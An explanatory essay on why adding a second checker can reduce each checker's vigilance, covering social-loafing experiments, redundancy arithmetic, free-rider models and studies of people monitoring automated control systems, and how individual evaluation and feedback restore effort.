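# Individual accountability and identifiability as remedies for reduced effort when several people check the same work

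## Why adding a checker can lower each checker's effort

Organisations often have two people approve the same thing, such as a payment, a drug order or a change to a computer program, so that the second can catch what the first missed. But adding a second approver can make both people less careful, because each assumes that the other will look closely. They may then both miss a fault that either would have caught alone.

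In a multi-reviewer check, two or more people examine the same item, and any one of them could catch the fault. Each checker may take less care because they know others are checking the same item, a drop called diluted vigilance. It is a form of social loafing, in which people tend to put in less effort when their work is pooled than when it stands alone. Shepperd (1993), in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, traces the research on social loafing back to Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who found in the nineteenth century that people pulled a rope harder alone than together.

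The usual proposal for restoring the lost care is to hold each checker individually accountable, a phrase that covers several conditions that can occur separately. Take two accountants who approve the same invoice. Both are responsible for it, because checking it is their job. If each signs in their own name, the work also has identifiability, meaning that anyone can trace an approval to the person who gave it. The work has evaluation potential only if somebody, possibly the accountant, can also judge whether the approval was right by comparing it with a standard, such as a later audit that shows which invoices were false.

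Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgment to someone who can reward or punish. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it similarly for public bodies: an actor must explain and justify their conduct, a forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. An auditor who quietly scores accountants and never asks for their reasons evaluates them without holding them accountable.

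How responsible people feel also depends on the size of the group and their role in it. Forsyth, Zyzniewski and Giammanco (2002), in *Responsibility Diffusion in Cooperative Collectives*, gave students in groups of two to eight a supposed test of group intelligence, then had each student divide 100 points of responsibility among the members. Members' shares shrank in proportion to group size, though the method partly guarantees this, since 100 points among eight people must average 12.5. It is more telling that students gave some members many points and others few, according to their roles. Forsyth and colleagues cite an older experiment in which groups of three boys laid out domino designs. All three did essentially the same work, but the boy who placed the first domino felt more responsible for the result.

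### The arithmetic of a second checker

Let p be the share of faults that one careful checker catches. That person misses a share 1 − p. If a second person checks with the same care, and the two miss faults independently, both miss the same fault with probability (1 − p)², and the pair catches

1 − (1 − p)².

If two checkers each independently catch a proportion p = 0.80 of faults, together they catch 96%. If each relaxes because of the other and catches only 60%, together they catch 84%. That is four more faults in a hundred than one careful checker would catch, but it takes two people's time. The second checker adds nothing once each person's catch rate falls to 1 − √(1 − p), which is about 55% for p = 0.80. This break-even rate is higher for better checkers. For someone who catches 99% alone, adding a partner gains nothing if both then catch 90%, and few managers would notice a drop of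 that size.

The formula is valid only if the checkers' misses are independent, meaning that one checker missing a fault doesn't change the other's chance of missing it. Shared blind spots violate this condition. Suppose one fault in ten is of a kind neither checker can recognize. A lone checker who catches 0.80 of all faults then catches about 0.89 of the recognizable ones. Two such checkers working at full effort together catch 0.89 of all faults, rather than the 0.96 given by the formula, and adding more checkers can't raise the total above 0.90. The break-even point also rises from 0.55 to 0.60, so the pair who slipped to 0.60 each now catch only as many faults together as one careful checker.

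In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) sorts related failures into two types, those in which one failure induces another and those with a common external cause. Both can occur in checking. A second checker may see the first one's approval and approve the item with little scrutiny, or both may have learned the job from the same faulty manual. Individual accountability might discourage the second checker from relying on the first one's approval, but it can't help either of them recognize a fault that the manual leaves out.

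### When more checkers make a weaker check

Engineers use this arithmetic when they fit a backup part. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned against applying it to people. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts were urging the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites, and Sagan argued that the extra guards could leave the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his observation that people who serve as backups know about one another, which is usually not true of machines.

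Sagan described three ways redundancy can backfire. An added unit can disable the rest, as when one jet engine catches fire and destroys the others. People can also take more risks with a system that feels safer. Sagan interprets the 1986 Challenger launch this way, because managers who worried about a seal stiffened by cold were reassured by a second seal behind it. Finally, people can shirk because they believe others will do the work.

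His illustration of shirking is hypothetical. As Bunn (2004) restates it in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards then work at 60% each, three at 45%, and six at zero. Bunn, a Harvard researcher on nuclear security, replied that the collapse comes from subtracting a fixed amount for each added guard. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95, effectiveness falls but never reaches zero. The table shows the results under all three assumptions, using 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, the pair formula extended to n people who each catch a share q.

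| Number of people | No slackening | Minus 15 points per added person | Times 0.85 per added person | Times 0.95 per added person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 84.0% | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 83.4% | 90.4% | 96.6% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 55.6% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| 6 | almost 100% | 0% | 91.2% | 99.5% |

So "a 15% fall" can mean a guard force that does worse than a single guard by the fifth hire, or one that levels off above 90% and then declines slowly. Bunn found the multiplying version more plausible because so many facilities keep large guard forces. That is weak evidence, since the people who hire guards could be making the mistake Sagan describes. Bunn also noted, more convincingly, that there were no public data on how strong the effect is.

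Bunn also gave a reason why adding people might raise effort. Some guards at US nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and with more colleagues they might stand and fight. Extra people can encourage someone who could not succeed alone. Checking is different because one careful checker is often enough to find a fault, so a second makes each check matter less.

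Later work supports a modest reading of Sagan. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2007) simulated a guard force on a computer and found that shirking led to wasted guards, while the outright loss of security came from infiltrators among the guards, a problem that shirking then made worse. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) found that people slackened when they believed a partner shared their monitoring task, enough that pairs did no significantly better than single operators. It is therefore a realistic worry that an extra checker will add little, but the extra checker does harm only if the slackening is severe or the extra person brings in a new way to fail.

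Real accidents seldom show which mechanism was at work. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, describes NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because its switches were upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers contributed to the crash. It may have, but a hundred diligent reviewers would also have missed the error if they all shared the same mistaken belief about the switches.

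Sagan and Bunn each assumed a rate of slackening. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derived it from the checkers' own interests. In Cheng's free-rider model an error is present with probability π₀, and each of n people misses it with probability π. A person can lower that miss rate at a cost c(π), and each further cut costs more than the last. If everybody misses the error the system crashes, and every member pays a penalty B. Each person weighs the expected penalty against the cost of attention, and when all behave alike they settle where

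π₀ · πⁿ⁻¹ · B = −c′(π).

The left side is the benefit of taking a little more care, and the right side is the extra effort it takes. The factor πⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that everyone else has missed the error, the only case in which one's own care matters. Adding people shrinks that factor, so each person lets their own miss rate rise.

Cheng proves that crashes become rarer as the team grows only if the marginal cost of attention is sensitive enough to the miss rate π (|π · c″(π) / c′(π)| > 1). Roughly, checkers ease off only a little if that brings quick relief, but ease off further if relief comes slowly. For the cost function c(π) = −k ln π, the expression equals exactly 1, and the probability of a crash is k/B for a team of any size. If a lone checker misses 0.20 of errors, two will each miss about 0.45 and catch 0.55. This is the break-even point again, here reached by checkers acting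 in their own interest.

In Cheng's model, checkers are identical, have no pride or sense of duty, and suffer only when the whole team fails. Individual accountability would change the last assumption. Suppose each checker also incurs a penalty D for a personal miss, even if a colleague catches the error. The gain from care becomes π₀ · (πⁿ⁻¹ · B + D), and the D term does not shrink as the team grows. But to impose this penalty, someone has to know what each checker decided, not just the team's result.

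Campos-Mercade (2020) modelled situations in which a good outcome needs just one person to take a costly action, and tested the model with a laboratory experiment and field data on bystanders. A lone individual is more likely than a group to produce the good outcome when most people are moral, but less likely when most are not. If this carries over to checking, a second checker is most useful among careless people and may do harm among conscientious ones.

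### Why a checker's effort may not seem worthwhile

Cheng's account resembles a psychological theory called the collective effort model. In this model, people work on a group task only as hard as they expect their effort to affect an outcome they value. The psychologists Steve Karau and Kip Williams developed the model, and it has since prompted a good deal of research, according to Southern Illinois University's news site (SIU, 2020).

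Shepperd and Taylor (1999), in *Social Loafing and Expectancy-Value Theory*, treat motivation as the product of expectancy, instrumentality and value, so a person does not try if any of the three is zero. Expectancy is the belief that trying harder improves one's performance, instrumentality is the belief that performance affects the outcome, and value is the worth of the outcome minus its drawbacks. In a group, instrumentality depends on three links. The person's performance must affect the group's performance, the group's performance must affect what happens to the group, and what happens to the group must affect the person. A checker's motivation can fail at any of these links. The checker may believe that a colleague would catch the fault anyway (the link that Cheng's πⁿ⁻¹ quantifies), that managers will release the product whatever the reviewers find, or that somebody else will get the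 credit for a clean release.

Shepperd uses the same reasoning to derive three causes of reduced effort, which for checkers amount to work that goes unnoticed, is dispensable or feels unfair. Dispensable work invites the free-rider effect, in which people hold back because others will secure the result without them. Shepperd and Taylor describe an experiment in which Norbert Kerr and Steven Bruun showed that this effect depends on the task. Participants blew air in pairs, each believing that they were either the stronger or the weaker partner. The stronger partners tried harder when the pair's better score counted, and the weaker partners tried harder when the worse score counted. Checking by several reviewers resembles the better-score condition because only one of them needs to catch an error, so a junior checker paired with an expert has the most reason to hold back.

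The sucker effect is a response to unfairness in which people hold back to avoid doing someone else's share of the work. Kerr had people pump air toward a set target. Those with a capable, hard-working partner did less than people working alone, which is free riding. Those whose capable partner slacked off also did less. They weren't copying the partner, because people who worked for themselves beside an idle neighbour kept up full effort.

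Identifiability mainly addresses the problem of work going unnoticed. When an approval carries a name, the checker can be credited for care or blamed for neglect. But a colleague is still as likely as before to catch the fault, so each checker's work remains dispensable. Names help with unfairness only indirectly, if checkers can see each other's records, and those records may show either that a partner is working or that the partner is not. Shepperd therefore proposes a different remedy for each cause: rewarding contributions, designing tasks so that each contribution is indispensable, and reducing the drawbacks of contributing.

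Organisations can take three measures beyond putting a name on the work. They can appoint a named owner, who is personally responsible for a check or the risk it guards against. This addresses dispensability, provided the owner doesn't assume that somebody else is also looking. They can keep individually logged judgments, which record each checker's verdict separately from the team's. Such a log can show that one checker missed an error even if a colleague caught it, as the penalty D requires. Or they can use pre-decisional accountability, which means telling people before they form a judgment that they may have to justify it, while there is still time to look again.

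None of these is sure to help. Hall (2015), reviewing research on accountability, notes that it can amplify cognitive biases as well as weaken them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He said accountability helps when people answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and are under no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

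## Why a name on the work is not enough without evaluation

Between 1979 and 1989, psychologists ran a series of experiments on what makes people stop loafing. In the early experiments, people who loafed in a crowd worked hard again once the experimenter could tell who had done what, so identifiability seemed to be the remedy. But the experimenter could also evaluate each person's work in those experiments. When later experiments separated the two, identifiability had little effect without evaluation. This is a problem for checking because few approvals are ever evaluated, even though nearly all of them have a name attached.

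### From shouting to scoring

Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, asked groups of six male students to clap and shout as loudly as they could for five seconds, sometimes alone and sometimes in twos, fours or sixes. The sound pressure per person fell from 3.7 dynes per square centimetre alone to 2.6 in pairs and about 1.5 in sixes. This drop alone doesn't prove that anyone loafed, because people who shout together may start at slightly different times or face different ways. Their sound waves then partly cancel, so a group can be quieter than the sum of its members even if everybody tries.

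The experimenters had students wear blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of six people shouting, to separate lost effort from poor coordination. On some trials a student believed that one or five others were shouting too, but was actually shouting alone. Students shouted 82% as intensely with one imagined partner as they did alone, and 74% as intensely with five. Lost effort explained about half the shortfall of real groups, and poor coordination explained the rest.

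Shouting effort fell by 18 percentage points with the first partner and by only 8 more with the next four combined. Suppose that catch rates in checking fell in the same proportion. Someone who catches 80% of faults alone would then catch about 66% beside a partner, and the pair would catch 88% if they missed faults independently. That is better than one careful checker but well short of the 96% that two careful checkers would catch. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows how effort in shouting translates into faults found.

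Latané and colleagues considered several reasons for the loss. Students might have expected the others to shirk, or might have aimed only for a noise that was loud enough, which is easier to reach with help. The explanation that shaped later research was that one person's noise disappears into the group's total, so a slacker can "hide in the crowd" and a hard worker gets no particular reward. Since everyone shouted both alone and in groups, some may also have saved their strength for the solo trials, where they would get credit for it. If either of these last two explanations is right, the loss should disappear when the experimenter can tell how loudly each member of a group is shouting.

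Williams, Harkins and Latané tested this in 1981, in an experiment that Shepperd describes in his review. Students again wore blindfolds and headphones, and shouted less when they believed one or five others were shouting too. The experimenters then gave each student a separate microphone and explained that they could now identify how loudly each person shouted on every trial. After that, students shouted just as loudly in supposed groups as alone.

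A microphone, however, both traces a sound to a person and measures it, so the experimenter can compare the reading with everybody else's. In 1985, Harkins and Jackson separated tracing from comparing by asking people to list as many uses as they could for an object. Some participants believed the experimenter would know which list was theirs, and others believed all the lists would be pooled. The experimenters also told half the participants that everyone had the same object and the other half that each person had a different one, although everyone actually had a knife.

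Participants listing uses for an object produced more when their lists were identifiable than when the lists were pooled, but only if they believed their lists could be compared with other people's. Twelve uses for a knife can be judged against other lists of uses for a knife, but can't easily be ranked against nine uses for something else. Similarly, signing an approval may not make a reviewer work harder if nobody will ever compare that approval with anything.

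In 1987 Szymanski and Harkins tested whether the evaluator had to be someone other than the worker. They told some participants in a similar listing task that the experimenter could evaluate their individual work, and told others that the experimenter could not. Half the participants also expected to learn the previous term's average score, so that they could judge their own performance. Participants worked harder if they thought the experimenter could evaluate them. Those who believed their lists were anonymous also worked harder if they expected to learn the average. Knowing their own score and having a standard to compare it with was enough, even if nobody else knew the score.

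Identifiability is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for greater effort. Naming people did not help when their work could not be compared, and anonymous people tried harder when they could score themselves. In an organisation, identifiability and evaluation usually go together, because a manager cannot evaluate a checker's work without knowing whose it is. But adding signatures only identifies the checkers, and the microphones were effective because they also made evaluation possible.

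### Watching the same part of a screen

Shouting tasks are a poor model of checking, because each person's noise adds to the group's total and louder is always better. Checking requires accuracy, and one checker who spots a fault may be enough. Vigilance tasks are closer to checking, because participants watch for occasional signals and either notice or miss each one.

Harkins and Petty ran such a task in 1982 with a television screen divided into four quadrants. Half the participants believed that three other people were watching the same quadrant as they were. The rest believed that each person had a different quadrant. The experimenters also told some participants that their responses were identifiable and others that their responses were anonymous. According to Shepperd, participants made few errors unless they believed both that they were anonymous and that others were watching the same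 quadrant.

When several reviewers check the same work, their contributions are redundant by design, and adding names leaves each checker as dispensable as before. Yet the identifiable watchers stayed careful despite having three supposed colleagues on the same quadrant, probably because they had something personal at stake. The experimenters knew when each signal had appeared, so they could count each watcher's misses regardless of what the other three saw. The personal penalty D in the extended version of Cheng's model represents this stake.

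Giving each person a separate part of the job also kept errors low, but in a checking team it means that each item is checked only once. If two people each take half the invoices and catch 80% of the false ones, the pair catches 80%. The pair in the earlier example, who both looked at everything and slipped to 60% each, still caught 84%. Splitting the invoices takes only half as much time, though, and each person could use the time saved to look longer. A team could also give both people the same invoice with different questions, so that one compares the amount with the order and the other confirms that the supplier exists. Each person's contribution is then unique, since no one else is answering the same question.

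A hard task can also make people feel that their contribution is unique. In another experiment, Harkins and Petty asked people to list uses for either a knife or a detached doorknob, working alone or as part of a supposed group of nine. Anonymous people listed fewer uses for the knife than identifiable people did, but both did equally well with the doorknob. Harkins and Petty had expected this because they thought people given a hard task would doubt that anyone else would duplicate their ideas. If the same is true of checking, reviewers are more likely to loaf on routine approvals than on problems they believe few others could solve.

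In 1988 Harkins and Szymanski tested self-evaluation with a vigilance task. *The potency of the potential for experimenter and self-evaluation in motivating vigilance* (Harkins, 2000) reports that participants who could evaluate themselves had to keep track of how many signals appeared. They were willing to do this and performed as well as people whom the experimenter would evaluate.

Self-evaluation no longer worked as well as outside evaluation once it took more effort. When Harkins doubled the number of signals, participants who could only evaluate themselves did worse than those who expected the experimenter to evaluate them. In related work, self-evaluation also led to poorer performance than outside evaluation when the experimenter set a stricter target. People seem willing to score themselves when it is easy, but a checker probably won't bother if it means keeping a private tally for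 months and then looking up which approved invoices proved false.

### Reading less before giving a verdict

In the vigilance studies, loafing led to errors that the experimenter could count. Loafing is harder to detect in tasks that require judgment, because two people can reach the same verdict after reading very different amounts of the material. In *Cognitive effort in additive task groups* (1985), Weldon and Gargano asked 23 men to evaluate a series of job descriptions, each with several features to weigh. Those who believed they shared responsibility for the task produced fewer evaluations and used simpler strategies than those who believed they alone were responsible.

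A further experiment with 41 men and women gave similar results. Weldon and Gargano modelled each person's ratings as a weighted sum of the job's features. People who shared the task ignored more of the features than people who judged alone, and their ratings were less consistent, in that the model predicted them less well. A second approver may likewise check the total on an invoice but skip the supplier's bank details, and the signature would not reveal the omission.

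People who share a task are often anonymous too, but researchers later treated sharing and anonymity as separate influences. Weldon and Mustari (1988), in *Felt dispensability in groups of coactors*, studied how shared responsibility and explicit anonymity affect cognitive effort. Price (1987), in *Decision responsibility, task responsibility, identifiability, and social loafing*, distinguished responsibility for a decision from responsibility for carrying out the task, and both from identifiability. These distinctions are useful in approvals, where the person who checks a payment is often not the person who decides to make it.

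Other evidence on judgment is less clear. *Increasing Productivity Through Social Structure* (Barefoot, Wiggins and colleagues, 1985) reports seven studies with a panel of 100 paid undergraduates at the University of North Carolina. Two concerned decision-making, and neither produced a clear loafing effect. The series also failed to confirm some results from physical tasks. Students who believed they were shouting with a partner produced about 15% less sound than when they shouted alone, but those who clapped were equally loud in both conditions.

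In one of these studies, students counted rapid tones through headphones, and the results complicate the idea that people try less when they work with others. When students had only a shared task or only an individual one, they made fewer errors with a partner (0.32 per series of tones) than alone (0.43). They made more errors on the shared tones only when they had to count their own tones at the same time. Barefoot and colleagues concluded that people may loaf because they give their limited attention to their individual work first.

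That seems a realistic account of many approvals. A programmer who reviews a colleague's code usually has their own code to finish, with a deadline and credit for the work, so they may give the review less attention even if they have no wish to shirk. If this is the main cause, evaluating reviews would make programmers pay more attention to them, but would take some of that attention from their other work. An organisation that measures only the reviews would see them improve but miss the harm to the other work.

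### How much evaluation and redundancy matter

Karau and Williams (1993), in their meta-analysis *Social Loafing*, combined 78 studies to estimate the size of the effect. Since the studies measured different things, such as noise, ideas and errors, they converted the results to a common unit, the standardised mean difference:

d = (mean when working individually − mean when working collectively) / standard deviation.

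The standard deviation measures how much people in the same condition differ. Suppose people working individually list an average of 20 uses for a knife, with a standard deviation of 5. A d of 0.44 would then mean that people in the pooled condition list 2.2 fewer uses on average.

The mean effect size (d) across the studies was 0.44, but it varied a good deal with the circumstances. The table gives the main figures, and its last column converts each d into the chance that a randomly chosen person working individually does better than a randomly chosen person working collectively. A chance of 50% means no loafing. The conversion assumes that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both conditions.

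| Studies compared | Loafing (d) | Chance that the individual worker does better |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.44 | 62% |
| Only individual work could be evaluated | 0.59 | 66% |
| Both individual and pooled work could be evaluated | 0.08 | 52% |
| Contributions were unique | 0.03 | 51% |
| Contributions were potentially redundant | 0.49 | 64% |
| Contributions were completely redundant | 0.44 | 62% |

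Loafing was close to zero when evaluation remained possible in the group, and also when each person contributed something unique. Both results fit the experiment with the quadrants. Completely redundant contributions produced no more loafing than potentially redundant ones, so a checker may ease off just from suspecting that a colleague is examining the same item.

An effect of d = 0.44 is moderate. People working alone do somewhat better on average, but many people in groups still outperform many of them. Whether this difference matters for checking depends on how much it lowers the catch rate, which d does not measure. A small drop in effort might not affect the catch rate when faults are obvious, but it could lower it considerably when finding a fault requires reading every line.

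Differences between rows may also reflect differences in the studies' tasks or participants. Most of the experiments randomly assigned participants to conditions, but the studies themselves were not randomly assigned to the "evaluation possible" category. The figure of 0.08 is persuasive mainly because individual experiments that varied evaluation directly supported the same conclusion.

Karau and Williams had to remove 39% of the effects as outliers, which suggests that loafing varies too much between settings for a single average to describe it well. It would be a mistake to subtract their average of 0.44 from the performance of every review team.

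### Where the laboratory results may not hold

Most participants in the 78 studies were students, and few of the tasks were complex. Loafing was smaller in field studies than in the laboratory, perhaps because people at work often know their colleagues and care about the result, whereas a student in a laboratory has little reason to care about shouting. Shepperd describes several experiments in which people kept up their effort for such reasons. At a secretarial school, students whose typing speed counted only toward a group total typed more slowly than individuals when grouped at random, but tended to type faster than individuals when grouped with friends. In another study, pairs of students came up with more thoughts about a proposed senior exam when it was for their own school than when it was for another.

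Rewards for the whole group can work too. Shepperd and Wright told some participants that they could skip a tedious memorisation task if their group listed enough uses for an object. Members of these groups worked as hard as individuals, even though nobody could evaluate their individual work. But Barefoot and colleagues found that monetary incentives had no effect on loafing. Group rewards may also work less well in checking, where one careful member can earn the reward for everyone.

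On complex tasks, evaluation may make people try harder without making them perform better. Shepperd notes that the presence of others tends to improve well-practised behaviour and impair unfamiliar behaviour. He also cites work showing that people who expect evaluation produce more ideas but less creative ones. In *Social loafing and social facilitation* (1989), 64 undergraduates worked through computer mazes, either alone or beside someone playing on another computer, and their scores were either identifiable or not. Performance depended on the complexity of the task as well as the other player's presence. Evaluation should help with a practised routine such as comparing a payment with an order. These experiments give less reason to expect a benefit when people are looking for a kind of flaw that no one has described before, which is more like the creative task.

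Later research has supported the main finding in at least one demanding setting. *Social loafing under fatigue* (1998) reports two experiments in which 64 male students worked almost continuously for 20 hours without sleep. In one, performance fell further over time among those who worked as a group than among those who worked individually. In the other, everybody worked in groups, and the researchers promised public feedback on either the group's result or each member's. Performance fell less when individual results were public. The remedy still worked on tired people, which matters because many checks happen late in long shifts. But public individual results combine a name, a score and an audience, and the experiment did not separate their effects.

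*Personal accountability and cooperation in teams* (Sonntag and Zizzo, 2018) reports a team production experiment, run in the laboratory and online, that varied how directly participants could trace output to a particular colleague. Participants produced much less when traceability was high, and their effort declined faster over time. Effort held up better when participants could choose whether to monitor one another. Sonntag and Zizzo's explanation is that high traceability forces everyone to see who is underperforming, while optional monitoring does not.

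This looks like the sucker effect, a refusal to carry a slacking partner. It is consistent with the earlier experiments, where individual scores went to the experimenter or the participant, and seldom to a colleague who might resent them. It suggests that organisations should consider who sees the scores. Checkers may stay careful if a supervisor reads their records, but putting those records on a shared screen could show diligent checkers that their partners approve everything in seconds.

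In a broader review, Baumeister, Ainsworth and Vohs argue that groups do better when their members have distinct identities and roles, which they link to specialisation, moral responsibility and efficiency. Their account combines the two conditions under which loafing nearly disappeared in the meta-analysis, because a person with a distinct role makes a unique contribution that others can evaluate. Two approvers with the same job title and instructions have neither advantage.

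### Why a pass is hard to score

In all the experiments where identifiability worked, the researchers had a standard for judging people's work. They could read a sound meter, count ideas or compare a watcher's responses with the signals they had put on the screen. Real checkers most often pass the item, and there is no such standard for judging a pass. Anyone can see who gave it, but usually nobody knows whether the item contained a fault, which is why it needed checking.

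Suppose an accountant receives 1,000 invoices, of which 10 are false. A careful accountant who flags eight of the false ones and passes everything else is right about 998 invoices, while a careless one who passes all 1,000 without reading them is right about 990. Both have put their name to every decision. The only visible difference is that one flagged eight invoices and the other flagged none, and even that is ambiguous, because a careful accountant whose batch held no false invoices would also have nothing to flag. To tell carelessness from a clean batch, a manager would have to check the invoices again or test the accountant with invoices already known to be false.

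Flags are easier to evaluate than passes. When an accountant flags an invoice, somebody usually investigates, so the accountant soon learns whether the flag was justified. If the accountant passes a false invoice, the mistake may be discovered a year later or never. The feedback is therefore mostly about needless flags, which gives accountants who want to look good a reason to pass doubtful invoices. Adding names to such a system could make them more cautious about flagging without making them read more carefully.

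Self-evaluation might help where managers cannot score individuals. An accounts office could tell its checkers how many false invoices were later found in last quarter's batch and let them compare that total with how many they had flagged. This resembles what Szymanski and Harkins offered their anonymous participants, and it needs no individual record. But it would depend on the office finding most of the false invoices, and on the comparison being easy enough that checkers bother to make it.

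Having two people check the same item also creates a kind of standard, provided each gives a separate verdict. Their answers are directly comparable, like those of Harkins and Jackson's participants who all had a knife. If one checker flags an invoice and the other passes it, somebody can find out who was right. But a checker's miss is exposed only if the partner catches the false invoice. Suppose 100 invoices are false and two checkers miss them independently. If each catches 80, the partner exposes 16 of a checker's 20 misses. If both have slackened and catch only 60, the partner exposes 24 of 40, and the 16 false invoices that both approved are recorded as agreement.

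## Individual feedback and blinding in two-person checks

When two people watch the same machine, they stay careful if each expects an individual score. Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin found this in experiments with a simulated chemical plant, where people had to catch an automatic control system's mistakes. Organisations can also use a blinded second check, in which the second checker decides without seeing the first checker's verdict. This stops the second checker from copying the first, but it doesn't give either of them a reason to check carefully.

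### Crews that did no better than one person

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment on whether a second crew member catches a computer's errors. In a flight simulation, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in crews of two. A computerised aid announced events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The gauges and the on-screen map were always correct. On average, participants overlooked 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews did not do significantly better than individuals on either count.

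This looks like loafing, but the experiment could not establish it. Skitka and colleagues (2000) counted each crew's errors but did not measure how closely each member watched. Only the pilot could press the response buttons, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. A crew might miss an event because the co-pilot had stopped watching, was busy multiplying, or noticed the event and said nothing.

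The experiment is better evidence that telling people to check achieves little by itself. Both members of every crew were told that they were responsible for monitoring. Some participants were also told to verify every instruction from the aid, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each one, but neither measure significantly reduced errors. Explaining the mistakes people typically make with such aids did help. Participants who received this explanation obeyed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, though they overlooked just as many unannounced events.

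Later experiments recorded what each person did. Domeinski and colleagues (2007) and Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, asked people to run several tasks at once, including monitoring an automated process. Participants who believed that a crewmate was monitoring the same process checked it less often than people who worked alone, and were more likely to miss a failure. This was clear evidence that individuals became less vigilant, but an organisation also needs to know whether a pair still catches more failures than one person would. Cymek and colleagues point out that neither study compared pairs with people working alone, and that those working alone checked so thoroughly that a pair could hardly have done better.

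### A control room with two operators

Cymek and colleagues designed their 2016 experiment to make this comparison. The 36 participants, 35 of them students, each worked at a screen for about 48 minutes, doing three jobs at once. They subtracted the current amount of a chemical from the required amount and ordered the difference, with ten seconds for each calculation. They opened and closed valves in a set order to replace the coolant in two vessels. They also monitored an automatic system that controlled a series of reaction chambers.

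Each of the 144 monitoring trials began when the system displayed a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it was about to take. The participant had five seconds to start a check before the chamber disappeared from the screen. To check the diagnosis, the participant clicked buttons that revealed the raw readings, and each click gave three more seconds. Every diagnosis depended on two readings, so the researchers counted a full cross-check only if the participant opened both. If the readings contradicted the diagnosis, the participant was supposed to switch that chamber to manual control.

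Some participants believed they were the only operator. The others met a partner at the start and learned that both would monitor the same chambers while handling their own arithmetic and valves. A wall separated the partners, and they were not allowed to talk. The instructions said the researchers would evaluate only the team's monitoring. If one partner caught an error, the other would not hear about it, but the trial would count as correctly checked for both.

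The table gives the average results. Its last two rows apply the pair formula, 1 − (1 − p)², to the rates for people with a partner and people working alone.

| Who checked | Full cross-checks out of 144 | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 | 78% |
| One person with a partner | 84.56 | 59% |
| Both partners combined | 125.00 | 87% |
| Predicted for two independent people at 59% each | 119.5 | 83% |
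| Predicted for two independent people at 78% each | 137.0 | 95% |

People with a partner made 25% fewer cross-checks than people working alone. If they had kept up the solo rate and skipped trials independently, each pair would have covered about 95% of the trials, but the actual pairs covered 87%. Each partner checked 59% of the trials, and pairs covered slightly more than two people would at that rate if they skipped trials independently, so the shortfall came from each person checking less rather than from partners tending to skip the same trials.

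Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second operator. On average, though, a lone operator left about 32 trials unchecked and a pair left 19. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), but an experiment this small could easily miss a real advantage of this size. The reported degrees of freedom also suggest that each pair's score was entered in the test twice, once for each member. If so, the comparison rests on even less data than it appears to.

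The shrinking of the pairs' advantage over time is a better reason for pessimism. Pairs did better than lone operators mainly during the first two of the twelve four-minute blocks. After that, lone operators checked more as they got used to the work, people with partners checked slightly less, and the pairs' advantage almost disappeared. Nobody knows whether the decline would have continued over a full shift.

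Participants with a partner did not report being less motivated, feeling less liable for the result or performing worse than people who worked alone. They did report feeling less solely responsible for the monitoring, as expected, since they had been told they shared it. A manager therefore probably can't find out whether checkers have become less vigilant by asking if they still take the job seriously. Participants may not even have felt they were slacking, because they shared the monitoring but were solely responsible for the arithmetic and the valves, so it was reasonable to give the monitoring whatever time was left. The tone-counting students in the Barefoot study similarly favoured their individual task.

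The automation in this experiment never failed because Cymek and colleagues wanted participants to trust it, as people come to trust reliable equipment at work. The researchers therefore measured how often participants checked the automation, but could not measure how many faults participants found.

### What an individual score changes

In 2013, Manzey and colleagues tested individual feedback as a remedy. They divided 46 participants into three groups: one worked alone, one believed a crewmate was monitoring the same process, and one believed this but also expected the researchers to track their individual monitoring and give them feedback on it. Participants who expected feedback cross-checked significantly more than those who believed they had a crewmate but expected no feedback, and they were also less likely to miss an unexpected failure.

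The main test is Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), which reports two experiments with a similar set of simultaneous tasks. The experiments again compared people working alone with pairs who were told that only the team's performance would be evaluated, and with pairs whose members expected individual feedback after the experiment. This time the automation failed, so the results include the faults participants found as well as the checks they made.

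When only the team's performance would be evaluated, participants found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. Participants who expected individual feedback checked about as often as people working alone and found about as many failures, so together the two partners caught more than a single person.

A 25% loss can cancel the benefit of a partner if the checkers are good to begin with. Let r be the share of the solo catch rate that survives when a person has a partner. If the partners miss faults independently, the pair only matches one careful checker when

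r = 1 / (1 + √(1 − p)).

For r = 0.75, this gives p = 8/9, or about 89%. Checkers who each catch 80% alone, and a quarter less than that when paired, still catch 84% together, as in the earlier example. With the same drop, checkers who each catch 95% alone catch 92% together, which is worse than one careful person. If individual feedback restores their full effort, the pair catches 99.75%. Feedback therefore matters most for skilled checkers, although their managers may think they need it least.

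Participants who were promised feedback still had a partner who might catch the same failure, so their work was no less dispensable. But a miss now counted against the person who made it, as with the personal penalty D in the extended version of Cheng's model.

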